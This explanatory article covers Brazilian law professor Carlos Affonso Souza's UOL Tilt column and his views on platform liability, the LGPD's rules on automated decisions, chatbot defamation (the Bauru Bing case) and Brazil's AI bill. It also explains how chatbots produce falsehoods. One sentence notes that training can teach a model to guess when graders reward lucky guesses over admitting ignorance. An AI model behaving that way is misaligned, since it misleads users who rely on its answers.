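# Carlos Affonso Souza's UOL Tilt column on AI and technology law

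## What is the column, and who writes it?

Carlos Affonso Souza is a Brazilian law professor who writes a column about technology and the law for general readers on UOL, a large Brazilian news and internet portal. He is also a director of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), which researches technology and public policy. ITS Rio sometimes refers to him as Carlos Affonso.

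Tilt is UOL's technology section. It is written for a general audience and requires no legal or technical training. In *Como é possível transformar gás carbônico num diamante valioso?* (2020), for example, a chemistry professor explains how carbon dioxide can become a diamond. The section also covers policy. In *Marcelo Zuffo no Deu Tilt*, an episode of its podcast, Zuffo describes dependence on chip technology as a risk to the economy and to national sovereignty.

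An undated profile from RioMarket, the industry event of Rio's film festival, lists five roles for Souza. He is a professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, where he teaches digital law and civil law, which includes contracts and compensation for harm. He is also a director of ITS Rio, a partner in the law firm Rennó Penteado Sampaio Advogados, and an affiliated researcher with the Information Society Project, a Yale Law School centre that studies law and new technology. Finally, he is a columnist for the portal UOL, where he was writing by November 2020. The profile gives no years for the other roles, so it shows only what he was doing when it was written.

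Two of these roles bear on how to read his opinions. ITS Rio works on public policy, so Souza may write about a bill on which his own institute has taken a position. The law firm may represent companies the bill would apply to, or people with claims against them. Neither possibility is evidence against his arguments, and both jobs presumably give him a closer view of how the rules work than most columnists have. But someone reading his column on, say, the liability of social networks could fairly want to know whether the firm represents one. The RioMarket profile doesn't list any clients.

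### One column, step by step

ITS Rio has published one of the UOL columns in English, *More proactive, social media takes on a new role in the US elections*. It is dated 5 November 2020, two days after Americans voted and before the television networks had called the result. It is the only piece under Souza's name on ITS Rio's English list of articles, where all the other signed pieces are by his colleague Ronaldo Lemos. The column is about content moderation (what social networks remove or hide), not AI. One piece from an election week is weak evidence of how he usually writes, and even weaker evidence of how he writes now, but it does show him explaining a legal problem in terms a lay reader can follow.

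The piece is under a thousand words long and opens by asking what makes the average American leave the house to vote, whether trust in a candidate or dislike of the other one. Souza then lists factors that had emerged since 2016: Russian interference, bots, fake accounts, conspiracy theories, and the use of voters' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. He mentions in passing that voting is optional for Americans. Brazilians need the reminder because most of them must vote by law, and his first example depends on voting being optional.

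That example is Instagram, which had announced that it would stop showing American users popular hashtags in its "recent" tab. Souza compares the decision to a rule his readers already know, that Brazilian broadcasters may not report exit polls until voting has ended. France bans even comments by candidates and their supporters, and for a longer period. He reasons that if voters could see more people posting "I voted for X" than "I voted for Y", supporters of Y might feel less motivated to vote, but he cites no study. The comparison works well for the effect on turnout but less well for the question of authority, because a legislature or an electoral court imposes an exit-poll ban on every broadcaster, whereas Instagram chose to change its own product. Souza doesn't discuss this difference and says only that the two are similar "in some way".

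Souza next discusses how Facebook handled a *New York Post* article about Hunter Biden, son of the Democratic candidate. The newspaper had used data from a laptop that Biden had supposedly left at a repair shop, and it accused him of trading on his father's position. Facebook sent the article to fact-checkers and meanwhile showed it to fewer people. To explain the term "circuit breaker", Souza first describes the trading halts that had made it familiar to Brazilians when the São Paulo stock market was falling, then the electrical device that cuts a current. He writes that Facebook's version stops content from going viral.

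The image is vivid but a little generous to Facebook. The São Paulo exchange halts trading when its index falls by a preset percentage that everyone in the market knows, whereas Facebook was judging a single article. Souza calls many of the facts in the story "highly dubious", which was a common view that week. The laptop turned out to be real, and federal prosecutors used data from it at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024. That does not prove the *Post*'s allegations, but it shows how hard it is to judge, in the last weeks of a campaign, which stories should be slowed down.

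The most lawyerly passage concerns Twitter, which blocked links to the same article under a policy against spreading hacked or leaked material and stopped the newspaper from tweeting. Jack Dorsey, then the company's chief executive, admitted to Congress that this had been a mistake. Souza argues that the policy, read literally, would also have kept Brazil's Vaza Jato articles off Twitter. Those articles exposed private messages between prosecutors and Sergio Moro, the former judge in Brazil's largest anti-corruption investigation, and almost all the major Brazilian media reported them. Souza asks whether such articles may appear in the press but not on Twitter.

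He leaves the question open, but the argument has force. A rule based only on how material was obtained will also cover important journalism, because much of it comes from leaks. A defender of Twitter could answer that no company would apply the policy so literally, or that Twitter could add an exception for reporting in the public interest. Either answer would mean conceding that the wording was too broad, and the exception would leave Twitter to decide what is in the public interest.

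Souza then turns to politics and writes more cautiously. He reports that Republicans saw the companies' moderation as censorship of conservatives, while Democrats saw it as an effort to curb misinformation and suspected that the Senate had summoned the companies the week before the election to make them relax it. He does not take a side. He adds that local television also shapes opinion and that social media is not always to blame. He ends by joking that the stars may have been at fault, since election day was also the last day of Mercury in retrograde.

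In the piece, he expresses his opinions through the comparisons, and he comes closest to a verdict in the Vaza Jato passage. He doesn't cite a statute, recommend a reform or advise the reader what to do.

### The Brazilian law in the background

The dispute over the *Post* article was about companies applying their own terms of use. The starting point for such disputes in Brazil is the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users and companies. For most content, the law originally made a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the post. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held that rule partly unconstitutional, so a platform can now be liable for many kinds of unlawful posts if it fails to act after a complaint.

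The LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, dates from 2018 and came into force in 2020. It sets the conditions under which companies and public bodies may collect and use personal data. It also lets people request a review when software alone makes a decision that affects their interests, such as refusing them credit.

Bill 2338/2023 is Brazil's proposed AI law. It would sort AI systems by risk, place heavier duties on the riskier ones and give rights to the people they affect. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, which must also pass it before it can go to the president.

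## What does he tell readers about chatbots and work?

Souza's column on the American election, the Marco Civil da Internet and the LGPD all predate ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. The "bots" he mentions in the column are automated social media accounts, not programs that hold a conversation. Readers therefore can't learn from the column how he explains chatbots, whether he expects them to replace workers or assist them, or what he would ask of employers and the state. The explanations and figures below come from other people and shouldn't be read as his views, but readers can use them to check a columnist's claims.

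### How a chatbot comes to state falsehoods

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that calculates how likely each possible next word (or, in most models, fragment of a word) is to follow a piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Teaching slides from the University of São Paulo (USP, 2024) show this by building up a Portuguese sentence: "The striker scored a goal in yesterday's match." The same opening can also lead to a goal in the second half, a headed goal, or a striker who "made a request to the fans". All four are good sentences, but the procedure doesn't check whether there was a match yesterday.

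The variety comes partly from a setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks a word other than the most probable one. Suppose the model gives three candidate words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the top word's probability rises to about 78%, and at T = 2 it falls to about 47%. A low temperature makes a chatbot's answers more repeatable, but it doesn't make them truthful. If the most probable continuation is false, the user will get the same falsehood nearly every time.

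The probabilities come from training, in which software feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. USP lists the training text for GPT-3, a 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT, as about three billion web pages, other pages that Reddit users had linked to, Wikipedia, and collections of books.

A model trained this way learns best the patterns that appear most often in its training text. Thousands of documents contain court citations in much the same format: the type of appeal, a number, the state, the reporting judge, and a date. Only a handful may mention a particular minor judgment. The model can therefore reproduce the format almost perfectly with very little information about the number, and whatever number it produces will look right. It then generates the following words based on that number, so the chatbot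 may add a summary of the judgment and even a quotation.

Further training after this stage can teach a model to admit ignorance, but it can also teach it to guess if human graders or tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". Many chatbots now search the web before answering, which helps a great deal with facts of this kind, though they can misread what they find.

A case from Bauru, in the state of São Paulo, shows how. In June 2023 a judge there ordered Microsoft to stop its search engine, Bing, from associating a local doctor with about a hundred accusations of sexual harassment. The doctor was in fact one of the people investigating such complaints for the state's medical council, and had told a journalist how many there were. Bing presented the investigator as the accused. Tilt covered the case that month in its news pages. The doctor, the complaints and the large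 number of them were all real, and only the relation between them was wrong. Someone who merely confirmed that the interview existed would have missed the error, so the familiar advice to ask a chatbot for its sources is incomplete. The user has to open the source and read it. (Whether Microsoft should pay for such an error is a separate legal question.)

Popular accounts often call chatbots "glorified autocomplete". The phrase fairly describes the basic step, predicting the next piece of text, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that the answers must be shallow or usually wrong. To predict the next line of a contract well, a model has to capture a good deal about contracts. It is harder to convey to a general audience that a chatbot can be right nearly all the time and sound exactly the same when it is wrong.

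### The lawyer's petition

In April 2023 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court fined a lawyer about R$2,600 over a petition written with ChatGPT. It is unconfirmed whether Souza wrote about the case. The lawyer had asked to join a case against the former president Jair Bolsonaro as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider who offers a court information or arguments. Electoral procedure doesn't allow this. The lawyer told the court about using ChatGPT and conceded that the arguments might not be the best ones. The judge treated the filing as litigation in bad faith.

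People often mention this case alongside *Mata v. Avianca*, in which, two months later, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers had filed a brief citing judgments that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. That check was worthless because the second answer came from the same process as the first.

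The two cases involve different faults. The Rio de Janeiro section of the Brazilian bar, OABRJ, has a guide to the ethical use of AI, with separate practical guidelines on disclosure, verification of content, confidentiality and professional competence. The Brazilian lawyer disclosed the use of the tool but still filed a request that had no prospect of success. The New York lawyers failed to verify the content. A rule requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI would have changed nothing in the Brazilian case, and in the New York case it might at most have prompted the judge to look up the citations sooner.

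A lawyer who pastes a client's contract into a public chatbot may also breach a duty of confidentiality, a problem neither case illustrates. Checking the chatbot's answer for errors doesn't prevent the breach.

The OABRJ guide also has a section on judges whom the authorities have investigated or punished, so the bar doesn't treat careless use as a failing of advocates alone. Among Brazil's higher courts, the Superior Court of Justice has its own system, Athos, to pick out cases it could resolve through binding precedents, and the Supreme Federal Court has Victor to help analyse whether appeals are admissible. Both systems sort cases that people have already written, and sorting is easier to check than a new legal argument. Brazilian courts receive so many lawsuits that it would be hard to argue for doing all of this sorting by hand.

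For a law firm, the value of a chatbot depends largely on how long its work takes to check. If a petition takes four hours to write, and a chatbot drafts it in ten minutes but a lawyer then needs three hours to verify it, the firm has saved less than an hour. Looking up citations is quick, but noticing that the draft has left out the best argument takes someone who knows the field, so the tool is probably more useful to an experienced lawyer than to a beginner. This is a problem for the hopeful view of AI as an assistant, because beginners have traditionally gained their experience by writing the drafts. Perhaps juniors can learn by correcting a chatbot's drafts instead, but the firm would have to give them the time it hoped to save.

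### Jobs, tasks and the evidence so far

"Will AI replace lawyers?" is a poor question, since a lawyer's job includes research, drafting, negotiating, calming clients down and appearing in court. In *Dessa vez é diferente?* ("Is this time different?"), an article for the Brazilian internet statistics centre Cetic.br, Meireles argues that indicators of AI's effect on work have to start from what workers do. But even good information about tasks isn't enough to predict the number of jobs. Suppose software takes over 40% of the work in an office of ten lawyers. The office could keep six of them and handle the same cases, or it could keep all ten, lower its fees and take on about two-thirds more cases, if there are enough clients who couldn't afford a lawyer before. With the same technology, the outcome depends on the demand for legal services and on what the partners decide.

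Estimates for Brazil vary with how researchers handle this problem. FGV IBRE, an economics institute in Rio de Janeiro, reports that about 5.2 million Brazilian workers are in the group most exposed to generative AI. That is about 5% of the little over 100 million people in work in Brazil. Exposure means how far the technology could perform or alter the tasks in a person's occupation. The institute also cites International Monetary Fund (IMF) evidence that around 20% of Brazilian workers combine high exposure with low complementarity, meaning that AI is more likely to do their work than to help them do it. It describes this group as the most vulnerable to losing their jobs. A columnist could quote either figure in good faith, but neither is a forecast of unemployment.

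FGV IBRE finds that exposure to AI is higher among women, the young and the better educated, in the Southeast, and in services, particularly finance and information and communication. Earlier worries about factory robots centered on different workers. Lawyers fit several of FGV IBRE's descriptions, but the IMF has classed them and judges as both highly exposed and highly complementary to AI, partly because society is reluctant to leave their decisions to a machine. It classed telemarketers as vulnerable.

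Souza's own institute, ITS Rio, covers the subject at length in *IA no Mercado de Trabalho*, a report whose subtitle is about who wins, who loses and who gets left for later. It discusses new occupations, retraining, national AI strategies, and how AI can replace or complement jobs. It gives nearly as many pages to daily working life, including the monitoring of staff, as to the demand for labour. This balance is sensible because most people who keep their jobs will still see them change. However, it is an institutional report, and its recommendations aren't necessarily Souza's, even though he is a director.

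Brazil's Congress has also considered the question as a matter of public finance. The Chamber of Deputies' *Inteligência artificial, automação do trabalho, empregabilidade e previdência social*, a strategic study with the deputy Hélio Lopes as rapporteur, covers automation and employability together with social security. The connection matters in Brazil because contributions on wages pay for much of the pension system. If a company replaces salaried staff with software, the contributions on those salaries stop, but retirees still need their pensions. Retraining helps with this only if the retrained workers find formal jobs, which many workers in Brazil don't have.

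## What does he say about machine decisions and harm caused by AI?

By October 2025 Souza was writing about law and technology for UOL every week, but it is unconfirmed whether he has covered refused loans, suspended drivers or chatbots that defame people there. His views on these subjects appear in slides he prepared for Congress in 2018 and 2024, and in his chapter on Brazil in a report on AI and free expression by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) for the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. He wrote these for legislators and specialists, so they are a better guide to what he thinks than to how he would explain it on UOL.

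### A refused loan

A bank's software might reject a loan application without any employee seeing it. Article 20 of the LGPD covers such decisions, which are based solely on automated processing of personal data, and expressly mentions credit profiles. Silva and Cruz find a right to review in the article's main text and a right to explanation in its first paragraph.

She needs the explanation first, because without it she can only ask the bank to reconsider. If she asks, the bank must give her clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. It might tell her that the software used her income, debts and record of late payments. It may withhold trade secrets, which probably include the exact weight of each factor. If it refuses to explain on that ground, the national data protection authority (ANPD) can audit the software for discrimination. An audit could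 help many customers, but she may still never learn why she didn't get the loan.

If the review found that the late payments belonged to someone else with the same name, the bank could correct the record and run the software again. But the payments might be hers, missed while she was in hospital and since paid in full. If the software takes no account of hospital stays, running it again on the same data will produce the same refusal. A person could read her explanation and approve the loan if the bank had authorized them to, but the LGPD doesn't require the bank to involve a person in the review.

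The law that Congress passed in July 2018 gave people the right to have a human review automated decisions. The government removed the requirement for a human reviewer that December. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that it would burden start-ups and reduce the supply of credit. *Direito à informação e à revisão de decisões informatizadas* (Sardinha, 2022) examines the rights to review and explanation in light of that veto.

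The change undercut one of Souza's examples. In *Inteligência Artificial & Regulação*, his 2018 slides for the Chamber of Deputies, he noted that data protection law mostly governs how companies build their databases but could also apply to how an algorithm operates. He gave two examples: the requirement of human review, which was gone by mid-2019, and the "so-called right to explanation", which remained.

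European Union law generally gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Where it makes an exception for a contract or for consent, the company must offer human intervention. Brazilian law instead allows the decision and offers a review afterwards. Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, and a co-author argue that the way legislators worded this right to review makes the Brazilian rules distinct, so a Brazilian court can't simply adopt the European answer.

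A requirement of human review does little to protect people unless the reviewer has the time, information and power to reach a different result. A reviewer who has forty seconds for each file and whose manager frowns on reversals will confirm nearly everything. The word "solely" in Article 20 also creates a loophole. If a bank pays someone to click "confirm" on each refusal, it can argue that a human made the decision and that the article no longer applies, which would leave the applicant with fewer rights than before. Souza cited the review requirement in 2018 without discussing what a reviewer should have to do.

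He came closer to this problem in 2025, when he wrote about Brazilian courts, some of which have begun using generative AI to draft parts of their decisions. In his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Souza argues that litigants must have the right to understand how such text was produced and whether it involved undisclosed biases. A judge signs the decision, so it isn't fully automated, but the signature doesn't show how much of the reasoning the judge did. He notes that Bill 2338/2023 requires human oversight and explainability in the public sector, but considers it uncertain how this will work in practice. He also calls the LGPD's rights to erasure, correction and review "imprecise" when a company uses personal data to train or run an AI model.

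The regulator should fix some of that imprecision. ANPD (2025) lists AI as item 7 on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026 and acknowledges that the LGPD obliges it to regulate Article 20. Its rules could define what counts as a review and how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article.

Article 20 also covers professional profiles, which makes it important for people who work through apps. In June 2024 the Superior Court of Justice held that a driver suspended by a ride-hailing company was entitled to know why and to ask for a review. The company could suspend the driver immediately for serious misconduct, but it had to allow a defence afterwards. Drivers lose income while they wait, so a month-long review is a poor remedy even if it succeeds. Souza's position on these cases is unconfirmed.

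### The doctor in Bauru

In the Bauru case, Bing presented a doctor who was investigating harassment complaints as the person accused of them. According to Citelli (2023), in *GPT-3*, the city's seventh civil court issued the removal order against Microsoft on 15 June 2023.

A removal order doesn't have to settle whose words they were, because Brazilian courts can order a company to take down either its own statement or a stranger's post. The question matters when the victim asks for money. Suppose Bing first shows the false answer on day 1, the doctor complains to Microsoft on day 10, a judge orders removal on day 40, and Microsoft complies on day 41, within the deadline.

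| How a court treats the answer | What the doctor must prove | Compensation in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's content, under Article 19 of the Marco Civil | Harm, and that Microsoft disobeyed a court order | None, because Microsoft obeyed |
| Microsoft's own output, with fault-based liability | Harm, and that Microsoft's carelessness caused it | Probably from soon after day 10, or from day 1 if releasing the tool was careless |
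| Microsoft's own output, with strict liability | Harm, and that a defective service or risky activity caused it | From day 1 |

Souza's chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues doesn't discuss the case, and it is unconfirmed whether he wrote about it on UOL, but the chapter does address the legal question behind it. He reasons that Instagram helps a user publish when it hosts a post, whereas a chatbot's text is produced by the company's own system, often after minimal prompting. He concludes that such text isn't third-party content in the traditional sense. Plaintiffs may therefore argue that it is the company's own speech or part of its product, in which case Article 19 would not protect the company.

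The doctor in Bauru had given a truthful interview about the number of complaints. No outside author had made the accusation, so there was no other person's post for the doctor to complain about. Microsoft would therefore have a weak defence in saying that Bing merely summarised what others had published. That defence would be good if a newspaper had wrongly accused the doctor and Bing had repeated it. The facts suit Souza's argument unusually well, but they would suit it less if a user had deliberately coaxed the chatbot into inventing a scandal and then shared the result, since much of the blame would fall on that user.

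If the answer is Microsoft's own output, the next issue is fault. Souza rules out criminal defamation in practice, because the offence requires intent and software has none. He says civil claims could rest on strict liability, which the Civil Code imposes on people whose activities create unusual risk and the Consumer Protection Code imposes on suppliers of defective products and services. The doctor needn't have used Bing to be covered by the consumer code, which also protects bystanders injured by a defective service. An on-screen warning that answers may contain mistakes wouldn't help Microsoft much, because it is addressed to the user rather than the person whose reputation suffers.

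Souza adds that courts may consider whether the company could have foreseen or prevented the output, and whether its safeguards were inadequate. A judge would ask the same questions to decide whether Microsoft had been careless. If judges also use them to decide whether a service is defective, strict liability loses much of its advantage for the victim, who again has to argue about what engineers in another country should have done. Souza doesn't resolve this tension, which may be unavoidable because no one expects a chatbot to be free of error and a court needs some standard for how much error is too much.

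He also writes that Brazilian case law doesn't yet directly address AI-generated content. The Bauru order was two years old by then, but a trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts, so his statement is fair if he meant the higher courts.

Removing a falsehood is harder with a chatbot than with a social network, which can delete a post. A chatbot can produce the same falsehood again in new words, and a filter that blocks the doctor's name would also block accurate answers about the doctor's work. Souza describes a similar obstacle to the LGPD's right of erasure, because once a company has trained a model on someone's data, it is technically and legally difficult to enforce that person's rights retroactively.

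### Article 19 before and after the Supreme Court

Souza set out a scheme of liability for content that comes from other people in *Democracia Digital*, slides he prepared for the Senate in 2024. The scheme concerns online platforms and doesn't mention AI. He lists strict liability under the consumer code or the Civil Code, but gives no examples of content that would fall under it. He also lists fault-based liability after a complaint, known as notice and takedown, for nudity, sexual scenes and child sexual abuse material. He puts copyright there too, with a question mark. He lists Article 19, which requires a court order, as a separate kind of fault-based liability. The scheme also includes criteria for removing content and greater transparency.

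Part of this describes the law as it stood, since Article 21 of the Marco Civil already provided for notice and takedown when someone shared intimate images without consent. He also seems to have been sketching a reform, because he mentions transparency and puts a question mark after copyright, but the slides are too terse to be sure. Either way, he reserved the heavier duties for particular kinds of content and kept Article 19.

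In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court made notice and takedown the usual rule for unlawful content and for accounts that users report as fake. Platforms are presumed liable for illegal content in paid advertising or spread by networks of bots, and they must act on their own initiative against a list of serious offences, including terrorism and crimes against children. But the justices expressly excluded strict liability under these new rules and kept Article 19 for defamation. So even after the ruling, the doctor in Bauru would still have needed a court order to claim compensation if Bing's answer had counted as someone else's content. The distinction between a platform's own output and its users' posts therefore matters more to victims of defamation than to most other victims.

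Souza had a personal stake in Article 19 as one of the main contributors to the Marco Civil, but his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues is restrained. He writes that the article had underpinned Brazilian platform regulation for over a decade, and that the case created the conditions for the court to become "more interventionist" as concern about online harm grew. He mentions critics who see the court's recent orders against accounts and whole platforms as a departure from its tradition of protecting speech, and the court's defence that it was protecting democracy. He also reports that the United States government complained of such orders when it raised tariffs on Brazilian goods. He does not say whether the justices decided the Article 19 case correctly.

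He warns that victims of AI-generated harassment or impersonation without nudity may lack the quick route to removal that Article 21 offers. He may understate how much the ruling changed here, since many of these victims should now have that route, at least where the material is unlawful and a user has posted it on a platform.

### From eight points to a bill

The 2018 slides for the Chamber of Deputies contain Souza's earliest known statement on AI regulation. He said that AI involves law, society, economics and technology, can make legislators and administrators more efficient, and increases information asymmetries. He said the discussion should include several sectors and take account of other countries' strategies, and that Brazilian law already contained "important elements" on liability and data protection. In his view, regulation could steer AI towards a positive social impact, but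 only alongside a discussion of the ethics that should guide it.

Only the sixth point, on existing law, has legal content. For liability, he cited the Civil Code and the consumer code as general rules, and the Marco Civil and the LGPD as specific ones. He quoted the main clause of Article 19. He also asked whether a machine that makes a phone call must tell the person who answers that it isn't human, a question that has since become much more common. He put this under consumer law, so he seems to have thought at the time that existing rules might settle it.

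Article 19 was a natural provision to cite in 2018, when the AI that most Brazilians encountered online sorted and recommended what other people had written. It became far less useful once chatbots were writing their own text, and by 2025 Souza was explaining why it might not protect the companies behind them. But his reliance on the two general codes had hardly changed. He writes in the chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues that the new mechanisms in Bill 2338/2023 don't radically depart from existing liability rules.

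Souza says the bill divides responsibility among developers, distributors and the organisations that deploy a system, according to their roles and what they know. It keeps the Civil Code and the consumer code in force. A judge could reverse the burden of proof when a system is so opaque that the victim couldn't reasonably be expected to prove the claim. A judge could also use the system's risk category to decide between strict and fault-based liability. Souza calls this "a subtle but significant shift".

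Souza expects strict liability to be more likely for high-risk or systemic-risk systems, while general-use or low-risk systems may be held to ordinary negligence standards. A search chatbot that answers a question about a local doctor isn't obviously high-risk. Microsoft could argue that its chatbot is low-risk and ask for the negligence standard, although the consumer code might already make it strictly liable. The doctor's lawyer would answer that the bill preserves the consumer code. Both arguments have support in the scheme Souza describes, and a court would have to choose between them.

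Prevention is a better argument for a dedicated AI law. Compensation comes after the harm, and only to people who discover it and sue. The woman whose bank refused her a loan may never learn that the software treats people from her neighbourhood unfairly. A duty to assess high-risk systems for bias and document the results could expose the problem before she applies. The Senate's text also gives people a right to human review of decisions by high-risk systems, with some allowance for context and the state of the technology. That would restore part of what the LGPD lost in 2019, though it would help the loan applicant only if the bank's software counted as high-risk.

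The case is weaker on the burden of proof. The consumer code already lets judges reverse it in consumers' favor, and the general rules of civil procedure allow something similar when one side has much better access to the evidence. Lawyers can already ask for this, but the bill would make the power explicit for AI, which might encourage hesitant judges to use it.

Souza describes the bill's Senate approval as a turning point and welcomes an amendment meant to stop officials from using "information integrity" as a pretext for censorship. He does not endorse the bill outright, but he does not argue that existing law makes it unnecessary either. He also reports objections from unnamed critics, who say that the high-risk category is broad and ambiguous, that regulators would have wide discretion and might use it for political ends, and that labelling rules could cover parody and art as well as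 malicious deepfakes. Senators had dealt with one worry about speech by adding Article 77, which leaves the regulation of online content, including the use of AI to moderate it, to a separate law.

He is more openly critical on copyright. The bill would require developers to publish summaries of their training data, which he thinks may be impractical for commercial models that rely on text from across the web. Its exception for training on protected works covers only non-commercial use by bodies such as libraries and research institutions. Souza warns that the absence of a broader exception, like American fair use, may hold back small Brazilian companies and open-source projects. The newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* has shown how much is at stake: in August 2025 it sued OpenAI and asked for the destruction of models that had incorporated its content. (*Folha* and UOL, which publishes Souza's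 column, belong to the same business group.)

His chapter is about free expression, so it focuses on how regulation can restrict speech. Even so, he objects to several measures because they go further than the harm requires. When the ANPD temporarily stopped Meta from using public Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI, he accepted that the agency's privacy concerns were legitimate but worried that such restrictions could also limit the lawful reuse of public debate. When the Superior Electoral Court banned avatars that impersonate candidates in the 2024 campaign, he suggested that AI-generated spokespeople with clear disclaimers could bring more people into politics. A defender of the ban could reply that many voters would see the avatar in a forwarded clip with the disclaimer cut off.
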